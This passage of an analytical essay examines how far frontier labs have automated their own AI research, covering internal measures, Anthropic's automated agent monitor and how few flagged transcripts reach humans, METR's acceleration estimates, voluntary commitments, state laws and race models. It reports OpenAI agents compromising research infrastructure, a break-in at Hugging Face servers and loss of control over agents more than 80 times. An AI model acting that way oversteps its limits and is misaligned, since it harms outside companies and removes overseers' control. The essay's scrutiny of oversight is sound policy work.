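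The most ordinary evidence may be the most convincing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel run by people. The researchers were probably getting help somewhere else.

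The success rates come closest to a test of an intern. OpenAI had an AI classifier decide whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably take. Success generally rose from January to July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. That probably excludes a lot of open-ended research, where nobody knows for months whether an idea was any good, so the rates describe the work that is easiest to check.

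OpenAI also sorted what its agents write by type of work, from deciding what to pursue to communicating results. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because an agent may settle a month of work in a few words, such as "drop the second idea."

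An intern also falls short of the High threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, which is equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career research engineer. OpenAI can therefore announce the intern and rate the model below High without contradicting itself. However, distinguishing the two levels requires judgement, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

OpenAI writes that the benefits of automated research "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full, aligned RSI. It wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards RSI. But it is still working towards aligned RSI, and calls this progress important for its mission.

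### Anthropic's index

Anthropic argued in June that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. On 17 September it published some of that evidence in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its computing power goes.

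The first measure is a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. The two levels that matter most here are:

- AL3, where AI works with people and can do large parts of a task under close direction. A researcher might ask Claude for a training script, read it, correct it and ask for the next piece.
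- AL4, where AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. A researcher might write "find out why scores fell after Tuesday's change, and fix it", then check the result.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated closely on at least another 64%, which put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured.

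Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. A model might misjudge how much its own family contributed. The records may also skew the ratings, because agents log everything they do, while a researcher who thinks about a problem for a week may leave one line. If the index follows the records, it will tend to overstate the AI's share of the work.

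The index also can't show how close Anthropic is to a closed loop, because it measures how much work AI leads but not which work. People still control everything important if the 26% is spread across routine debugging. But if it includes an entire line of research, Anthropic may already have a small version of the arrangement that, as Pistillo and colleagues warned, averages could hide. A breakdown by project would show which is the case.

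In August, about 30,000 agents did research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. A second system reviews work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

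People see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Nobody could read a billion decisions, so automating the monitoring is sensible, but people are then mostly trusting the monitor. That trust is justified only if the monitor picks the right 50 cases for them to see. Anthropic could test this by having agents misbehave on purpose in known ways and counting how many of those cases reach a human.

In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic says it would expect these numbers to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of frontier development, the same condition it attached to its June pledge to slow down. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic released these figures days after Amodei called for an industry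 slowdown.

### Is Anthropic moving twice as fast?

Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for AI research at two years of progress in one, or twice the normal pace. In August, Anthropic's Risk Report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

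METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then gave a higher figure on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

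METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 with their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The last column shows, for each result, how much progress a year at the new speed would bring.

| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate from benchmark scores | 1.9 times | 23 |
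| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Central estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | 17 |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR | 24 |

The drop to 1.4 complicates the headline finding. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. These explanations have different implications, and nobody outside the companies can yet choose between them.

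Anthropic and METR may disagree less than their numbers suggest, because they made different comparisons. METR's 1.9 compares this year with earlier years, while Anthropic's August statement compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, research without AI would have run at 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the earlier rate, and AI multiplied that rate by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. That is less than 2 but consistent with the "at least 1.5" in the September card.

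The choice of models is another part of the explanation. thezvi points out that, looking only at Anthropic's public models, one could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed much apart from one jump. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9 times.

The baselines also differ. Anthropic's threshold uses the average pace from 2018 to 2024, while METR's baseline starts in March 2024. If progress in METR's baseline period was 6% faster than the 2018–2024 average, METR's central estimate would be over 2 by Anthropic's measure.

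METR reviewed the evidence it was shown in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic seemed to have passed the threshold already.

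Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. METR's reviews have had some influence before. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review of the same section of Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public version to match. Passing the threshold requires Anthropic to report, not to stop, so the dispute is about reporting until Anthropic changes the policy.

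Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, saying it could help competitors. That reason is fair but convenient, since the same information is commercially valuable. METR could share its main conclusions freely and publish a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, which are better terms than most outside reviewers get. But readers still have to trust METR's analysis.

### Twelve times as productive

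Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the benchmarks show. Those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR collected these estimates through interviews and informal Slack polls.

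Amdahl's law could reconcile a 12-fold gain with a 1.9-fold one. If AI makes about 52% of the research process 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole process takes 0.48 + 0.52 ÷ 12 = 0.52 of the time, which is 1.9 times as fast. However, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, which is hard to explain if nearly half of the process is no faster. Staff are probably overestimating the gain, and the 12-fold figure is also for the newest model, while the 1.9-fold figure covers a whole year.

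Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Because coding is only part of research, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much this would raise a researcher's overall productivity (Kwa 2026). In every economic model he tried, productivity more than doubled, assuming that a line of code is still worth as much as it used to be.

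A common textbook model for such a calculation sets research output equal to *C*ˢ × *R*¹⁻ˢ, where *C* is code, *R* is everything else a researcher does, and *s* is the share of time spent coding. If *C* rises eightfold and *R* stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8ˢ. A researcher who codes half the time becomes 2.8 times as productive, and one who codes a third of the time becomes twice as productive. But if agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and these figures fall to 2 and 1.6. The values of *s* are invented, but they show how much the result depends on whether the code is padded. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second human did.

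Making researchers 2.8 times as productive doesn't make the lab 2.8 times as fast, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. AI is therefore a more likely cause, so limits on training compute alone might not have prevented the acceleration.

Anthropic kept building models throughout. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. It finished the last one in September or October, around the time of Amodei's first essay or soon after. Anthropic had offered to slow down only if its rivals verifiably did the same, so this didn't break any promise. Its fastest recorded progress came in the same months as its call for a slower pace.

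### Microsoft AI

Microsoft is harder to compare. Suleyman said in 2025 that Microsoft was pursuing RSI, but he did not say how much of the work on its MAI models is done by agents. MAI-Thinking-1 wrote test conversations, which shows that Microsoft uses AI output in development, but not how widely.

A figure like Anthropic's 26% would be more useful from Microsoft than from anyone else, because Suleyman's position depends on a bound he hasn't specified. If he said it was safe when AI led a tenth of Microsoft's research, and later said the same when it led half, people could at least see that the bound had moved. Suleyman has proposed that labs tell third parties how capable their models are, and those disclosures could easily include this figure.

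### What OpenAI stopped, and where the computing power went

OpenAI has published unusually specific figures on how a pause affects research. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which provided sealed compartments for agents to run programs in. It soon restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their work around them.

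OpenAI used far less computing power for reinforcement learning over a period that included the two-week pause on models intended for deployment. Work on the largest models didn't stop entirely, but between 20 July and 6 August most experiments with Astra-class models, measured by chips used, tested the new safety and security measures.

On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks brought a second round of restrictions, which limited Astra to OpenAI's more secure environments. In the following week, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

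Those percentages imply that, of every 100 chips in the work OpenAI analysed, about 25 had been running Astra-class models and 75 other models. A week later, roughly 10 were running Astra-class models and 88 other models. The restrictions moved about 15 of every 100 chips away from the most capable model and took only about two out of use.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem, writing that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses" and that discussions about pace should cover what to do with it. It doesn't say how much of the work on other models was safety research; a large share would make the switch look better. A pause that specified a use for the chips, such as alignment work, would be much harder to avoid than one that specified a model.

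By 6 September, only some of the paused work had resumed, under stronger controls. OpenAI released Astra that same month. The pause delayed the company, probably at real expense, but did not keep the model off the market for long.

### Would a company stop research that was going well?

OpenAI's summer pauses followed a security failure and then a worrying cybersecurity test result, not a finding that research had become too fast. Meta's delay, which Zuckerberg cited in September, also concerned a particular model. These cases show that companies will accept delay when a model looks dangerous, and sceptics of voluntary restraint should concede this.

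A company's response to a security failure doesn't show that it would stop a productive research loop. In a security failure, something has visibly gone wrong and outsiders are angry. In a self-improvement loop, experiments succeed, scores rise and every team gets what it wanted, so anyone asking for a halt can point only to the rate of progress, not to any damage. Anthropic came close to this situation in 2026. METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had passed its early-warning threshold, and the company finished two more models by October.

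OpenAI could reply that it did interrupt its research loop. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, skills a research agent needs, so pausing this training on a lab's best model also delays the agent that would have helped build the next one. By this account, a two-week pause after a break-in slows the loop as much as a two-week pause for any other reason.

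The shutdown of the container service probably did slow OpenAI's research for a while, but the company's other figures suggest that most of the loop kept running. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August. In mid-August, agents were working three times as many hours as people, and OpenAI was moving chips from Astra to other models. OpenAI had removed its best model from part of the process, and the rest continued with the models available.

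Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model is better evidence, because no safety incident prompted it. Amodei presented it as part of an effort to prevent full RSI, so it is the case closest to a company slowing a working loop. Like the 14-day wait, though, the delay doesn't stop Anthropic's existing models from doing research. The announcement is weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions than whether it starts pretraining in January as scheduled and reports what it learned from the extra weeks.

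The two companies are also looking for a shared limit that could trigger a stop before anything goes wrong. Four days after Amodei's second essay, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, as OpenAI had done the month before. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39.

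Kaplan welcomes OpenAI's idea of common limits but says that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for them, which a complete system would have to make up for. He also notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The training that OpenAI paused in the summer was reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would not have triggered the pause or reflected any effect from it. The share of research that AI leads and the speed of progress compared with earlier years are closer to what Kaplan says companies must avoid. Anthropic already measures the first, and METR has estimated the second.

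## How AI companies have kept earlier promises, and what the law can enforce

The shared limits that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing in late 2026 would be voluntary, like most of the safety promises AI companies have made since 2023. Researchers have checked some of those earlier promises, and companies have mostly kept the ones to publish or test something. They have a worse record on promises that require giving up computing power or time, and a limit on self-improvement would require giving up both.

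### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed, for example, to test their own models for flaws by attacking them, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

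In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two people separately made each of the 480 decisions and agreed 75.6% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

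The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic on 80%, Google on 77% and Microsoft on 73%. Apple came last on 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did best on promises they had other reasons to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average for weights as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The second figure can't be right, because with 11 zeros and nobody above 66.7%, the average can't exceed 20.8%.)

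These scores mostly measure disclosure. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public document, and a company may have good reasons not to publish how it guards its weights. Scores can also be too high, which matters more for judging promises. Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves, not leaks or press reports, and gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

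### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies made a promise much closer to rejecting dangerous self-improvement. The signatories, eventually twenty of them, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also made the easier promise to publish safety frameworks, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not done so.

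Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks that companies published against 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at its peers would score 54%, three times the median, which is therefore about 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also found the commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes the same point and argues that outsiders should check. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning such reviews. Without them, nobody outside a company can tell whether it has ever reached the point where the Seoul promise requires it to stop.

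### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where 4 is an A. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did worst on existential safety, where none scored above C- and most scored D or below.

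The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. They also thought the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that its panel includes prominent people who share its concerns. Reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody can trace a C+ to a particular broken promise. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one.

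The index grades nine companies but not Microsoft, whose AI chief has been the most consistent in rejecting unbounded superintelligence. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in.

### Two promises that concerned the inside of a lab

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, over four years. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to giving it the promised 20%.

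OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" on safety and was committed to doing it. Neither statement addressed how much computing power the team had received.

Unlike most statements about self-improvement, OpenAI's July 2023 promise included a number. It offered safety a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the time, over four years, but this could be read in two ways. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity that month and doubled its capacity every year, it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 unit-years to use over the four years. Reserving a fifth of the original 100 units throughout would give safety 80 unit-years, or about 5% of the total. Spreading a fifth of one year's capacity over the four years would give it 20 unit-years, or 1.3%. The doubling is hypothetical, but any fast-growing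 company can keep a promise like this while the share of its capacity that goes to safety falls sharply. OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver.

The other case is Microsoft's joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. It said they had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment, and that the board had already reviewed several models, including GPT-4. On paper this was a good rule, because it specified what would trigger a review and who would decide.

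In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times he had heard that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said the board approved them afterwards.

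The tests were small, so this breach is better evidence of how a promise fails when people are in a hurry than of how dangerous Microsoft's conduct was. A product team went ahead, the board found out later, and the public learned of it more than a year after that. A rule that a person must approve every training run could plausibly fail the same way.

### What a scorecard can show about restraint

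Wang and colleagues gave 14 of 16 companies full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they didn't make models that generate either. This problem would be much worse for promises about self-improvement. Every company would currently get full marks for never running a closed loop across its whole research process, because Anthropic and OpenAI, the two that publish the most about their research, still report that people set the priorities.

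A score for how well a company keeps its promise to reject unbounded recursive self-improvement would be meaningful only once the company could break that promise. The evidence would then be internal records, such as those showing who chose a research goal and who started a training run. Scorers who rely on public documents can't see those records, and a company that keeps its promise produces no event for them to notice. They can check whether the company has a written rule, names the person who applies it, and lets outsiders inspect the logs.

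They can also check how a company treats employees who report a breach, which may matter more than the quality of its published framework when the promise is about conduct inside a lab. Insiders were the source of both the superalignment story and the India story, which Microsoft at first denied. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Meta strengthen its whistleblower protections and criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

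### Binding a company to its own framework

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, gives the state some power to punish AI companies for breaking their promises. It took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and implement a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. Private citizens can't sue over a company's failure to comply.

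Under SB 53, each company decides what to put in its framework, so the law binds it mostly to promises it chooses to include. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework but not in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. If the state treats only the second document as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, it can't enforce the halt directly. Anthropic's 14-day wait would become much stronger if Anthropic wrote it into the framework it publishes under the law.

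A company can also revise its framework, which SB 53 requires it to review every year. Anthropic dropped its automatic pause less than two months after the law took effect.

SB 53 comes closest to covering self-improvement in its rules on internal use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. But the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't require developers to report who sets research goals or approves the next model, so a lab whose agents chose their own research goals would have to mention this only if its own assessment connected it to harm on that scale.

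SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and a break-in at another company's servers doesn't clearly qualify. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls the narrower coverage a mistake.

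The law also has no systematic way to verify compliance, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom signed two more laws in September 2026 that could help. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors with standards for their independence.

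### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, builds on California's approach. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When she signed the act, Hochul said the state could sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

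According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The requirement starts in 2028. The state will receive the full report, and the public will receive a redacted summary. If a company has written a rule about who approves training runs, this is the most useful provision in any of the three state laws for checking whether the company kept it.

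The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show compliance by following a code of practice under which they adopt a safety framework. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is much more than in the United States.

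The EU AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. It would probably not cover a research agent that a lab never sells and uses only to build other models, although it would cover the model that the agent helps to build. The European Commission can fine a developer for giving it misleading information, but that doesn't cover what an executive tells a journalist.

| Law | In force | Which safety statements it covers | Maximum penalty |
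|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The published framework; materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Required reports; false statements | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | False statements, 1 January 2027; framework and audits, 1 January 2028 | Misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | The attorney general enforces through civil action |
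| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Information given to the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Already in force | Misleading statements by any business | $2,500 per violation |

### Interviews and blog posts

California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The ban isn't limited to official filings, so as worded it can cover an interview or a blog post. A chief executive's statements on behalf of the company probably count as the developer's, while an engineer's private opinions probably don't. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

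A company's promise is misleading if the company never meant to keep it or keeps repeating it after giving it up, but it isn't false just because the company later breaks it. A prosecutor would need internal evidence to prove that a promise was misleading in either way. When Suleyman wrote that Microsoft isn't building superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits", he made no factual claim that a court could easily find false. A claim that a person had approved every training run in the past year would be easier to disprove, because a single log entry could show an unapproved run.

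This gives companies a reason to stay vague. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the rule encourages them not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. Amodei and Altman still published long essays on the dangers of AI eleven months after the law took effect, but the essays contain far more opinions and proposals than checkable claims about what happens inside their labs.

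Prosecutors have so far relied on older and broader law. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, though the Unfair Competition Law can also cover violations of other statutes. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, but failed to follow its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

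This is the closest any case has come to treating it as illegal for a developer to contradict its public safety assurances. The complaint also cites the rush towards recursive self-improvement as one reason oversight is essential, but it doesn't allege that pursuing self-improvement is illegal.

Bonta says OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court had ruled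 on the state's allegations when it filed its complaint.

California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which wouldn't trouble OpenAI. A court could count far more violations if it treated each misleading statement, or each person misled, separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is seeking a court order changing how the company works. That order could constrain OpenAI more than any penalty in SB 53.

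Florida had already sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on its users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state named Altman personally, accused the defendants of deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation. An executive who reassures the public about safety can be sued personally. But a state attorney general needs to show deception or harm. Florida points to ChatGPT's users as victims, and California to hacked companies and governments. If a company quietly let agents take over its research and nothing went wrong, there would be no obvious victims, and a prosecutor would need a specific false statement.

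## Whether a developer can slow down without the others

None of these laws requires a company to slow its research, so a company that slows down puts itself at a disadvantage. Suleyman, Anthropic and Pachocki all argue, in different ways, that a company that holds back alone falls behind its rivals.

The argument against slowing down alone depends on two claims, that a lead is valuable and that one company's restraint does little to reduce the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the first claim as a formula for two rival economies. Each one's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so an economy that pauses alone becomes less secure. The formula leaves out the danger that AI poses to both economies, and including it changes the answer.

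### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally matched companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow their automated research or continue, with invented payoffs. If both slow, each gets 3. If only one continues, it takes the other's customers and gets 4, and the other gets 1. If both continue, each gets 2, because both spend heavily and neither pulls ahead. The table gives A's payoff in this game and in two variations.

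| What the companies do | Plain game | With a catastrophe cost C | With a penalty F, detected with probability v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A continues, B slows | 4 | 4 − C | 4 − vF |
| A slows, B continues | 1 | 1 − C | 1 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 − C | 2 − vF |

In the plain game, A does better by continuing, whatever B does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both slowing down.

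Now let C be the expected harm to each company from a catastrophe, meaning its probability times its severity, and suppose both companies face it if either one continues. If B slows, A compares 3 with 4 − C, and slows when C is above 1. If B continues, A compares 1 − C with 2 − C. C cancels, so A continues however dangerous the race is. Because C cancels only when the rival is going to continue, mutual slowing and mutual continuing are both stable once C is above 1. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar cancellation in its model of the race to AGI and concludes, by contrast, that the fear of being beaten will dominate on both sides.

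Which of the two happens depends on trust. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is the better choice when *p* × C is more than 1. If C is 2, slowing is better only if A thinks B is more likely than not to slow. If C is 10, a chance above 10% is enough. If C is below 1, A continues even if it is certain that B will slow.

A company that says "we will slow if others do" may not mean it. If it puts C at 5, it would slow down once its rival did, but if it puts C at 0.5, it would carry on even after its rival had stopped. Nobody can tell which kind of company it is while everyone is continuing, so two sincere companies can both keep going for years because each doubts the other.

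Even a single company's position may be unclear. Zuckerberg said in September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow. On 22 November his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

If C is replaced with a penalty F for continuing, and an inspector has probability *v* of catching a company that continues, slowing is the better choice once *v* × F is more than 1. The detection rate must be above 20% for a penalty of 5 and above 50% for a penalty of 2. This holds whatever the rival does, so A no longer has to trust B. By this measure, the $1 million that California can seek per violation is almost no penalty for a company of OpenAI's size.

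With both danger and a penalty in the game, A slows when

*p* × C + *v* × F > 1.

If C is 2 and A gives B a 30% chance of slowing, the first term is 0.6, and a penalty worth slightly over 0.4 brings the total above 1. Companies that already fear a catastrophe therefore need less policing than companies that don't. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter was in effect a request for a higher *v*.

Real companies choose again with every model, which also helps them cooperate. Suppose two companies each slow down as long as the other does, and return to racing permanently once they catch the other cheating. Until its rival notices, a cheater gets one point more per round than it would by cooperating, and afterwards it gets one point less. If a company values each round at 90% of the one before, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least seven rounds. Self-improvement could undermine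 this arrangement, because a company that pulled far enough ahead during the hidden rounds wouldn't need to fear the race that followed.

### What race models add

The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates all of these companies' promises. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

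When no team knows how capable anyone is, each chooses

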